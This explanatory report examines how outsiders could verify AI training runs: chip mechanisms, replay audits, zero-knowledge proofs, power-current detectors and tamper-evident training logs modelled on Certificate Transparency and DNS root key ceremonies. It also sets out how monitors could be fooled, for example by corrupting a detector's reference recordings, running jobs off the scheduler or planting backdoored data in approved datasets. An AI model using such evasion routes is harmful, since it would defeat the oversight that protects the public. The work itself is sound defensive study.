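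A government could use the same hardware to shut down companies it disliked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges "significant potential for abuse" and proposes requiring several countries' signatures and keeping the mechanism out of personal devices. It also argues that governments frightened enough to adopt FlexHEG would impose some kind of oversight anyway. This last argument is the weakest, because the ability to disable the chips would remain available to a later government with different aims.

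A lab may be safer starting with chips that report every job to a custodian but can't block any. This wouldn't prevent violations, but nobody would be able to switch off the lab's chips.

### Chipmakers and the Chip Security Act

Chipmakers could stop most of this by refusing to cooperate, since they control their chips' designs and firmware. A dispute over a much simpler feature suggests how they might respond. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make companies track exported AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

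Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, lawmakers should be wary when the industry says something can't be done. But locating a chip is far easier than enforcing rules on what it computes, so NVIDIA's private view doesn't show that FlexHEG is practical.

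The bill is not yet law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bill would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of the advanced AI chips they export or monitor their inventory. The draft that Newsroom America describes would also accept inspections or company declarations, so exporters might not have to change their chips.

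Without waiting for the law, NVIDIA said on November 30 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Neither the law nor NVIDIA's requirement covers American labs' domestic data centers or involves checking what a chip is training.

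## Checking a training run without trusting the chip

A signed training certificate is only as reliable as the key inside the chip, and chips that enforce rules on their owners are years away. An auditor who doubts the hardware could repeat part of the training, ask for a mathematical proof that the lab trained the model correctly, or attach a sensor to the chip's power cable. Repeating the training is the most developed method, and it suits small post-training runs better than its inventors intended.

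### Snapshots and training transcripts

Researchers first proposed rechecking parts of a training run as a way to prove who owned a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the idea to government rules on very large runs. In Shavit's design, each chip pauses at random moments and records a hash of the piece of the model in its memory. The lab keeps a transcript of the run, with the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector later picks chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks the lab for the transcript of the run that produced them. The inspector tests the transcript by repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next and comparing the results.

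Shavit still relied on the chip's firmware to record the hashes, although inspectors would check for physical tampering. Shavit calculated that if an owner had 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so the same chance of catching one the size of GPT-3's would require about 24,300 inspections.

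Shavit acknowledges that the framework doesn't apply to small runs. Each chip would record a snapshot only about once every ten days, so the 32 chips in the earlier example, running for 80 minutes, would record an average of 0.18 snapshots in total. An inspector who examined all 32 chips would find nothing from the run about 84% of the time.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for ways to test the transcript itself using less compute. They found that a model briefly predicts text it has just trained on better than other text. An auditor can therefore test each checkpoint on a small sample of the text that supposedly came just before it. With a 1% sample, they estimated that their new tests would use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. Their method also calculates the random seed, which sets the starting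 weights and the order of the data, from a hash of the dataset. If the lab later changes even one document in the transcript, the order no longer fits the checkpoints.

The memory test can't find data that the auditor doesn't know about. Retraining a segment can, if the auditor chooses the right one. In experiments on the small model GPT-2, it exposed a segment with 5% extra data from another source. Choi and colleagues say their tools can't yet detect backdoors and would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That much data might be enough to plant a secret loyalty. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training.

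### When honest reruns disagree

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a match. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that two training runs with different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models, while a few steps from a known starting point are nearly repeatable. "Nearly" is the difficulty. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits:

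- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small number disappears in the rounding
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because the small numbers add up first

An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of circuits, and the order of addition can vary between chip models or even between runs. *Hawkeye* (2026), which studies how to reproduce this arithmetic on an ordinary processor, warns that even correct computations may not match bit for bit. An auditor could accept small differences, but Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights might be enough to insert a backdoor.

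The alternative is to fix the order of the arithmetic. The company Gensyn did this for a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which it trained on 48 H100s in about 30 days. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on an ordinary computer, including a Mac, and get exactly the same bits, according to Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) in *OPEN-1B*. Fixing the order made training about five times as expensive as with standard, well-optimized software.

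Most of that overhead comes from getting identical results on different kinds of hardware, so it is much smaller when the auditor uses the same type of chip as the lab. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, though they expect more difficulty when many chips share each calculation. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Exact replay therefore looks practical for small post-training jobs but unproven for frontier pre-training.

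### One false segment among thousands

Rerunning everything would double the cost of training, so most designs check a random sample. Suppose a run has N segments, k of them are false, and the auditor reruns m. Each check misses the false segments with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance of finding at least one is:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

For a run with 5,000 segments, this gives:

| False segments | Chance of detection, 50 rerun | Chance of detection, 500 rerun |
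|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 500 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

The formula allows the auditor to pick the same segment twice. If the auditor reruns m of the N segments without repeats, the exact chance of finding a single false one is m/N, so reaching 90% would take 4,500 of the 5,000. Random checks are good at exposing a lab that falsified a large part of its record, but an executive who wants to plant a loyalty may need to falsify only one segment. Checking later segments wouldn't help, because the lab computed them correctly from the altered weights.

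Auditors might do better by checking unusual-looking steps first. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the model's error changed and how far the weights moved. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the high-ranked group included 9 of 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49% or 67% when it worked and lengthened it by 38% when it failed, and a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which to expect.

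Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to divide up the work until they have checked every step. Their run had roughly 85,000 steps, so this would take many volunteers or a long time, but it would leave no unchecked segment where someone could hide something. It also requires publishing all the training data, which few frontier labs would accept.

### Replaying small jobs in full

Sampling saves money on large runs, but a small job costs so little that the auditor can repeat all of it. Replaying the 42-chip-hour example would cost another $125. If a lab's post-training used 1% as much compute as the earlier 86.4-million-chip-hour run, replaying every post-training job would take 864,000 chip-hours, or about $2.6 million at $3 an hour. At 10%, it would cost about $26 million, which is expensive for an audit but small compared with what a lab spends on a new model.

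Reinforcement learning would be the hardest part to replay. The lab would have to save the random choices behind each answer the model produced during training, along with the responses of any outside tools. No published test has replayed all of a frontier lab's post-training.

Replay can distinguish an authorized job from an unauthorized one of the same kind, but only if the auditor has an independent record of what the lab authorized. If an executive secretly trains on an unapproved dataset, replaying the run with the approved dataset will produce different weights, so the executive would have to declare the real dataset to get a match.

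Replay, like a hardware certificate, can't detect harmful examples added before the dataset was approved. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model, along with collusion between the auditor and the company doing the training.

### A network recorder and its critics

Replay also covers only the jobs that a lab hands over. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording data as it moves, so that the lab has to explain everything its machines sent or received. The 2026 working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It is meant for a treaty between rival states, but a custodian could use the same approach in a lab's own data center:

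1. Optical splitters copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers to a simple device, which hashes it.
2. The hashes go to the custodian, while the lab keeps the data.
3. The custodian later picks some hashes at random, and the lab must supply the matching data to a sealed room with no outside network connection.
4. Computers chosen separately by the lab, the custodian and a third party repeat the work that supposedly produced the data.
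5. The room releases a result only if the computers agree.

The custodian wouldn't have to trust the fast AI chips that redo the calculation. A small, simple computer would give the chips the inputs but not the result the lab claimed, so they could match it only by doing the calculation.

Cankaya wants the system to use parts already on sale and to cost less than 10% as much as the machines it monitors. It is still only a design, and its detailed example covers a customer's question sent to a finished model. Training would be harder to record because the chips exchange far more data with one another, so the custodian would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or sample its fastest links.

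On the LessWrong version, one reader objected that exact replay of training would mean freezing every layer of software, since any update could break it, and expected this burden to push serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal for running finished models. The reader accepted this but maintained that training was different. In answer to another question, Cankaya suggested starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones after the fact until methods for checking training are ready, which partly supports the reader's point. This order is sensible for a treaty, but it postpones the checks on training that a training-integrity rule needs.

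Readers also worried about false alarms. If honest faults often cause mismatches, the custodian may get used to dismissing mismatches, including those caused by cheating. Cankaya's paper lists this as an unsolved problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one undetected hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the 86.4-million-chip-hour run would have about 860 to 8,600 errors. The 42-chip-hour run would have at most about a 0.4% chance of one, so an executive would find it much harder to blame hardware for a mismatch in that run.

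Another objection was that the system can't monitor a data center that nobody knows about. Cankaya agreed and considered this mainly a political problem. For a single lab, the custodian could at least start looking for hidden data centers in payment records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A lab might refuse to let any outsider handle its data, even in a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof would let the lab show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Cankaya calls this "plan B", to be used if the technique matures.

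The cost of producing proofs has been the main obstacle. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Another system, cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, needs about 250 seconds to prove one small fine-tuning step on a model of that size. An earlier estimate put the cost of proving a whole training run at about 500,000 times that of the training itself.

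Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present a blueprint that would reduce the work of proving a training run by proving only a sample of the calculations. Despite their title, they have not proved a run. Before training, the lab publishes hashes of its training specification, dataset and starting weights. During training, it adds hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the traffic between servers, which makes it harder for the lab to invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. The auditor then picks a training step and some of the numbers calculated in it. The lab repeats the step and proves that those numbers follow from the published hashes.

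If the auditor checks 4,605 numbers from a large table and 1% of the table is wrong, the chance of missing the error is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one number in a million is wrong, the chance of catching an error is about 0.5%. A false training step can also go unnoticed if the auditor never picks it, as with replay.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the lab would pay an extra $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run the scale of Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, mostly to keep the arithmetic in a fixed order. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months from their June 2026 paper, or until mid-2029.

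They also list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the chips' normal arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. If such a proof is impossible, they say the protocol will need a redesign. The blueprint also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, so it doesn't yet fit many current models or much of post-training.

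A finished system could distinguish an authorized job from an unauthorized one if an outsider held the hash of the authorized specification and dataset. If no outsider held it, a lab could produce an equally valid proof for a job that only the chief executive had approved. The lab could also promise in advance that, for example, a public filter would flag less than a certain share of its data, and then prove that it kept the promise. This would help against poisoned data only if the filter could recognize the poisoned data.

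The main advantage over replay is that many people could check the same proof without seeing the lab's secrets, so an executive would gain less by winning over a single auditor. But a lab willing to show one auditor its post-training data could use replay without waiting until 2029.

### Measuring a chip's current

A physical sensor doesn't depend on the lab's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Earlier detectors learned from labeled examples of training, but Kimpson's learned only from recordings of permitted work, in this case idling or running a finished model, and flagged anything that looked different. With this method, an auditor wouldn't have to predict how somebody might disguise a training run.

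The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, some only about five seconds long. The median delay was 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during declared inference could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. An auditor could choose to investigate only when several connected chips raised alarms together, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a model with 168 million weights. The disguises also weren't designed to fool this detector.

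The method depends heavily on its reference recordings, and the company under suspicion controls the chip while the auditor makes them. If the auditor leaves out some kind of permitted work, false alarms make the mistake obvious. When idle time was left out, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupt recording can go unnoticed. If the company trains a model while the auditor is recording, the detector may learn to accept training. It would then miss hidden runs and raise no alarms during declared work, so it would appear to be working perfectly.

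Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recordings and spread them over several days. They should also occasionally run known training to check that the detector catches it. Passing that test isn't conclusive, because one corrupted detector still caught openly run training but missed a disguised run. The test has to resemble the hidden work the auditor is worried about.

On a training cluster, this method can't tell an authorized job from an unauthorized one of the same kind. The lab trains there legitimately, so the detector's reference recordings have to include training. Kimpson found that when training made up 7% of those recordings, the detector flagged none of a new run that fine-tuned all of a model's weights. A current probe also can't show which dataset a job used or who approved it.

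This kind of detector would be more useful on machines where the lab has promised to do no training, such as those that serve customers. If an executive borrowed 32 of those machines for an 80-minute run, a detector that performed as well as Kimpson's would raise the alarm more than an hour before the run finished. The auditor would still have to look at the job before accusing anyone, because Kimpson's detector reacted just as strongly to undeclared non-AI work.

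## Brokers' records and web certificates: training logs held by outsiders

An auditor who detects an unexpected training run has to compare it with a record of what the lab authorized, and that record is useful only if the lab's executives can't rewrite it. US stockbrokers and the companies that vouch for websites have kept records under similar conditions for years. Both systems protect entries well after they're made, and the web's system also gives people a strong reason to make them.

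### Storage that a broker can't erase

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep certain records. Since 1997 it has let them store those records electronically. Until recently, electronic records had to be kept in write-once storage, which at first meant optical disks such as CD-ROMs. The SEC later accepted software that prevents anyone from changing or erasing a file.

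A broker also had to hire an outside firm, called a designated third party, with access to its electronic records. The firm filed a written promise to help regulators download them. If the broker failed to produce a record after reasonable notice, the firm would provide it, so executives couldn't block an investigation just by refusing to open the files.

According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), examiners usually took records from brokers' everyday systems, which are easier to search, rather than the write-once copies. They would ask for the write-once copy if they suspected somebody had altered a record. Brokers complained that they were paying for a second system only to satisfy the rule. A lab might make the same complaint about a write-once training log, but one of the main reasons to have such a log is to check records when someone suspects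 alteration.

### Naming an executive instead

In 2022 the SEC gave brokers an alternative to each requirement. A broker can now replace write-once storage with an audit trail that records every change or deletion, when it happened and who made it, so that the original can be re-created. It can also name one of its own executives in place of the outside firm. The executive can appoint two deputies and rely on up to three specialists to retrieve the records, but remains responsible for producing them.

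The industry had argued that the third-party requirement was outdated and that giving a third party access to client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". The SEC at first proposed removing the third party's role entirely. NCC Group objected in a comment that brokers have a clear incentive to cooperate when regulators can get the records another way. The SEC kept the third party as an option.

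Naming an executive is reasonable for brokers because the SEC supervises them and can punish a firm that withholds its records. For a training log, naming an executive would be useless if that executive were the suspect. An audit trail has a similar weakness if the lab controls the software that records changes.

A separate part of the rule requires companies that store a broker's records to promise the SEC access to them. Cloud providers said they couldn't promise this because their customers control access, so in 2022 the SEC let them make a weaker promise instead, to help where they can and not to obstruct. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, still wants the requirement repealed. Its *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) reports that some providers refuse to sign, and that the SEC has "rarely—if ever" used the provision to get a broker's documents. The provision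 may still deter people even if the SEC never uses it. But the refusals point to a problem with having a cloud provider hold a lab's log, because a provider that has an encrypted log but no key can't show its contents to an auditor.

### The certificate missing from DigiNotar's records

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate to make sure the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities sign these certificates, and a browser accepts signatures from any authority it trusts.

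On July 10, 2011, an intruder first succeeded in issuing a fake certificate from the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, according to the investigators, Fox-IT. More fake certificates followed. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the breach became public around August 28, seven weeks later, after Chrome showed a user in Iran a warning about a certificate and the user posted about it on a forum. Chrome had extra protection for Gmail that most websites lacked. The breach exposed some 300,000 Iranians, SecurityWeek reported.

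Fox-IT's *Interim Report* explains that the serial number of the fake Google certificate wasn't in DigiNotar's own records, so nobody knew how many other certificates the intruder had issued without a record. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. It concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not mean that nothing had happened.

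CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* counts 531 known fake certificates but says the true number can't be established. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and its owner closed the company.

The intruder had to break in before being able to sign valid certificates and edit the logs, but a lab's leaders may already have equivalent powers over training records.

### Certificates that browsers refuse

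After the breach, engineers at Google proposed Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs of certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes how an authority submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, the log operator's promise to add the certificate by a deadline. Browsers can then refuse certificates without timestamps. Chrome and Safari have done this since 2018, so a certificate that isn't logged is nearly useless.

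Someone has to check the logs to detect fraud. Google can watch them for certificates that name google.com and complain about any it didn't request, but a small business that never checks gets much less protection.

Detection can also be delayed, because a browser accepts the promise before the entry appears. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a fraudulent certificate could be in use for up to twice the deadline before anyone can find it in the log, or two days if the deadline is one day. A small post-training run can finish in 80 minutes, so a lab's servers should wait for the entry before loading a new model.

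### Proving an entry with 20 hashes

Certificate Transparency stores its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has four entries, whose hashes are h1, h2, h3 and h4. The operator combines them in pairs:

- h12 = hash(h1, h2)
- h34 = hash(h3, h4)
- root = hash(h12, h34)

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies only h4 and h12. The person checking hashes the third entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the published root. Changing any of the four entries would change the root.

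Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 entries, which is 2²⁰, needs 20.

| Entries | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof, at 32 bytes per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

The operator can also use the tree to show that it has only added entries. Suppose the log grows from four entries to seven. The new root is the hash of the old root combined with h567, a hash that covers the three new entries. Anyone who saved the old root needs only h567 to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes can take more hashes, but a log of 1,048,576 entries never takes more than 21.

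### One log with two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two trees. In a training log, one tree might include a secret job, so that the lab's servers would accept the resulting model, while the custodian saw another tree without that job. Both trees would pass all the tests above. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that users of a log could compare the roots they have received, a technique known as gossip, but they leave the details to others.

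Later designs use witnesses, independent organizations that sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are five witnesses, and the servers and the custodian accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting histories would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse to do this. If the rule required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

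A lab could use witnesses without revealing its training methods, because they see only hashes of the log entries. This also means they can't tell whether an entry is true.

### What a training log would record

A training log could have one entry when a job starts and another when it ends. A start entry with no matching end entry would then be a reason to ask about the job.

| Information | When recorded | What an auditor could do with it |
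|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the starting weights, code, settings and data | Start | Check that the lab used approved files |
| Random seed | Start | Repeat the job |
| Purpose and intended effect on the model | Start | Compare the stated aim with the data |
| Approvers' signatures | Start | Ask them what they approved |
| Serial numbers of the chips and start time | Start | Match the job with the provider's records |
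| Hash of the resulting weights and end time | End | Trace where a model came from |

The log should also cover the decision to put a model into use. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to record who approved each deployment, what tests they ran and how they meant the model to behave.

A full record of every training step would take too much storage, so someone has to decide how much detail is enough. Brokers had a similar worry about the audit trail, and the SEC clarified that the trail covers the finished daily record of trades rather than each update during the day. A training log could likewise cover each job and saved checkpoint, and an auditor could replay the steps in between if necessary.

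The log would be small. If a lab starts 5,000 jobs a week and each job adds two 2-kilobyte entries, the log would reach 1,048,576 entries, or about two gigabytes, after about two years.

Somebody also has to keep the data and code behind the hashes, which take up far more space than the hashes do. Brokers must keep communications for three years, according to SIFMA. A lab should keep its training records longer, because one model can pass a secret loyalty on to the next. A sensible minimum would be as long as anyone uses the model or its descendants.

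### Who writes the log and who can read it

The lab's job scheduler is the best source for most of an entry, since it already tracks the code, data and chips assigned to each job. The compute provider could separately record which chips were busy and when. Both would send their entries to a custodian outside the lab, who would keep the log and have witnesses sign its roots. The custodian could still collude with the lab, as some of Gujarat's auditors did with factories, but couldn't alter an old entry without changing a root that the witnesses had signed.

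Publishing the training log's entries, as Certificate Transparency does with certificates, would reveal too much. Laurie and colleagues warn that people can search certificate logs for website names that would otherwise be hard to find. Competitors could similarly learn from a lab's log when it trained its models and on how many chips.

If a lab only replaces the sensitive details with hashes, a competitor who suspects that it used a particular public dataset could hash that dataset and look for a match. The lab should therefore mix a secret random number into each hash and reveal the number only to people who need to check the hash.

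Different people could then have different access:

- The public and the witnesses see the signed roots and the number of entries.
- The custodian reads the entries, but not the code or data behind the hashes.
- An auditor can inspect the code and data for selected jobs at the lab.
- Each approver gets a notice of every entry that carries their name.

The custodian would take on the designated third party's former role, with a written duty to give the auditor any entry that the lab refused to produce. It would need a separate copy of the log and the means to read it.

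Training logs would be harder to check than web certificates. Google knows which certificates it requested, but no outsider knows which training jobs a lab should have run. The notices to approvers would partly make up for this, because an engineer would recognize an approval they never gave. The notices wouldn't help if the chief executive had chosen a willing approver.

### The job that nobody entered

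A hash tree can prove that nobody has changed or removed an entry, but not that the log includes every job. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because a job that was never logged leaves no gap in the sequence.

Brokers have had this problem on a large scale. According to SIFMA, the SEC brought over 90 cases and imposed more than $2.2 billion in penalties over "off-channel" communications, which are work messages that employees sent outside record-keeping systems. Write-once storage couldn't preserve these messages because they never reached it.

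SIFMA considers the penalties unfair. It says the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to stop the messages, and that two SEC commissioners noted the cases revealed only recordkeeping and other administrative violations. It wants to protect firms that have reasonable policies, even if some messages go missing. That is fair for banks when the missing messages are about trivial things, such as an employee running late. The same protection would be risky for training logs, because the executives under suspicion would write the policies. A lab can also log its jobs automatically, which is much easier than capturing messages on employees' own phones.

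Brokers have also struggled to tell which messages they must keep. The rule covers communications about a broker's "business as such", a phrase that dates from 1961 and that nobody has defined, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The SEC's agenda for October 2026 included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). A training log could use a simpler test and cover any operation that produces new weights, so an executive couldn't leave out a job by calling it an experiment.

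### Three remedies for missing entries

The first remedy is to stop relying on staff to write the entries. The scheduler could be set to start a job only after the custodian confirmed receiving the job's entry, which would prevent honest mistakes and most casual evasion. But a chief executive could have 32 chips removed from the scheduler's control. The provider's entries would still show that those chips were busy, although the provider couldn't supply the hashes of the code and data. In a data center that the lab runs itself, both sets of entries would come from people who work for the chief executive.

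The custodian could also compare the log with the provider's bills. The comparison would need to be chip by chip, because a small run wouldn't show up in monthly totals. It also wouldn't cover chips that an executive rented elsewhere.

The most promising remedy is for servers to refuse weights unless they come with a signed history and a proof that each record in it is in the log, under a root that enough witnesses have signed. The signed history alone wouldn't be enough, because lab leaders who controlled a signing key could produce a valid record and keep it secret. DigiNotar's fake certificates also had valid signatures. If the record has to be in the log, lab leaders must show it to the custodian before they can use the model.

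This works on the web partly because certificate authorities don't control browser makers. A lab's check would likewise have to run where its executives couldn't turn it off, such as on the machines of a cloud company that serves the model to customers. The lab's research machines would need the check too, but applying it there would be harder because staff constantly load experimental weights.

| What an executive might do | Scheduler writes the entries | Custodian checks provider's records for each chip | Servers refuse unlogged models |
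|---|---|---|---|
| Tell staff not to log a job | Prevents it | Exposes it | Block the model |
| Use chips removed from the scheduler | Misses it | Exposes it | Block the model |
| Rent chips from an unlisted provider | Misses it | Misses it | Block the model on the lab's servers, but not elsewhere |
| Log the job under a false description | Misses it | Misses it | Accept the model |
| Add bad data to an approved dataset | Misses it | Misses it | Accept the model |

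None of the three remedies would catch a false description, but the entry would commit the lab to the data's hash before anyone had reason to investigate. An auditor could later demand the data behind the hash, and the executive couldn't substitute a harmless dataset because its hash wouldn't match. The executive might claim the lab had lost the data, so the rules should treat missing data as a violation in itself.

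## The internet's root key and shared custody of training controls

Witnesses can stop a lab's executives from rewriting a training log, but somebody still needs the power to repair the log, update it or turn it off. If one outsider holds that power, the executives have only one person to win over, and the lab can't get the log repaired if that person disappears. A threshold scheme avoids both problems by requiring a set number of keyholders from a larger group to act together. The internet's naming system has used a threshold scheme since 2010.

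### Volunteers from 17 countries

The Domain Name System turns a name such as example.com into a computer's numerical address. Its top level, the root zone, points to the operators of .com, .org and every other ending. Computers check that nobody has tampered with the answers by using digital signatures, which trace back to a single root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, manages this key through its IANA unit.

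Copies of the root key are kept in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, inside hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that sign data without revealing the key. Each site has seven volunteer "crypto officers". IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to take part before a module can sign anything. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them must combine their shares to recover it. The volunteers must come from separate organizations and can't be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders from 17 countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe, and 12 more people who serve as backups.

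The officers can't use the root key from home because each officer's smart card stays in a deposit box at the site. The officer takes away only the metal key to the box (RIPE NCC, 2020). Employees control the safes and the room. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the security depends on who can physically reach the cards.

Four times a year, officers meet at one of the sites to sign the keys that Verisign will use for daily work over the next three months. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* calls for an outside auditor and an employee who records any departure from the script. IANA tries to have four officers present in case one drops out. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one keyholder describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags. IANA broadcast the latest ceremony, on November 12, 2026, and its *Root KSK Ceremony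 63* (2026) provides the script, the machines' logs and footage from three audit cameras.

### A broken safe and a pandemic

IANA planned a root key ceremony in El Segundo for February 12, 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found a faulty security mechanism on a safe, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Repairs began on Friday, February 14. On Saturday, Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock, and that the ceremony would start that afternoon, California time. The three-day delay did no harm because IANA signs months ahead.

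The pandemic was a bigger problem, because it kept officers around the world from traveling to the April ceremony. In March, IANA proposed a ceremony with only staff present. IANA would get three officers' cards by having the officers send in the keys to their boxes or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the cards without the officers there would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

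IANA avoided the drill by having four officers send their credentials to four stand-ins in the Los Angeles area (Davies, 2020, *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*). The stand-ins were ICANN employees (ICANN, *Conducting a key signing ceremony in the face of COVID-19*). Seven people held the ceremony in person while the officers followed online. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

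This was a sensible response to an emergency, and ICANN carried it out in public with the officers' cooperation. But it showed that ICANN's staff can use the root key without an outsider present. The main protection the officers provide is making secret use very hard. A lab's executives might accept being noticed if they needed only 80 minutes, so a lab's keyholders should keep their signing devices themselves, away from the lab's buildings.

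### Splitting a secret between three people

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known way to split a key in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17:

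f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

- Holder 1 receives f(1) = 8
- Holder 2 receives f(2) = 11
- Holder 3 receives f(3) = 14

Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0, where its value is the secret:

- Holders 1 and 2: the slope is 11 − 8 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5
- Holders 1 and 3: the slope is (14 − 8) ÷ 2 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5
- Holders 2 and 3: the slope is 14 − 11 = 3, and 11 − (2 × 3) = 5

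One holder learns nothing about the secret. A share of 8 fits a secret of 5 with a slope of 3, but it also fits a secret of 1 with a slope of 7, and every other number from 0 to 16 is equally possible. To require three holders, the dealer adds a random x² term, because it takes three points to determine that kind of curve. Real systems use very large primes instead of 17.

The dealer that splits the key and the machine that later combines the shares each have the whole key. An executive who controlled either could copy it and would no longer need the people who hold the shares. IANA therefore generates the key that protects its backups inside a security module and exports it only as shares.

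### Signing without assembling the key

With a threshold signature, the holders never put the key together. Each one uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one. As a toy version, suppose that signing means multiplying the message by the key modulo 17. If the message is the number 4, the correct signature is 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves 3. For holders 1 and 2, the equation of the line gives the key as (2 × 8) − 11, so each can do half of the calculation:

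- Holder 1 sends 2 × 8 × 4 = 64, which leaves 13
- Holder 2 sends −11 × 4 = −44, which leaves 7
- Together, 13 + 7 = 20, which leaves 3

Neither holder has calculated the key. The toy version isn't secure, because anyone who saw the signature could divide it by the message to recover the key. Real schemes use operations that nobody can practically reverse. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so no dealer ever knows the key.

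IANA doesn't use threshold signatures. Each of its modules contains the complete root key, and the officers' cards switch the module on.

A lab might do better with a simpler method than either of these, in which each holder has an ordinary signing key and the lab's machines require three valid signatures before accepting a change. The record would then show which three people approved it, whereas many threshold signatures look the same no matter who took part.

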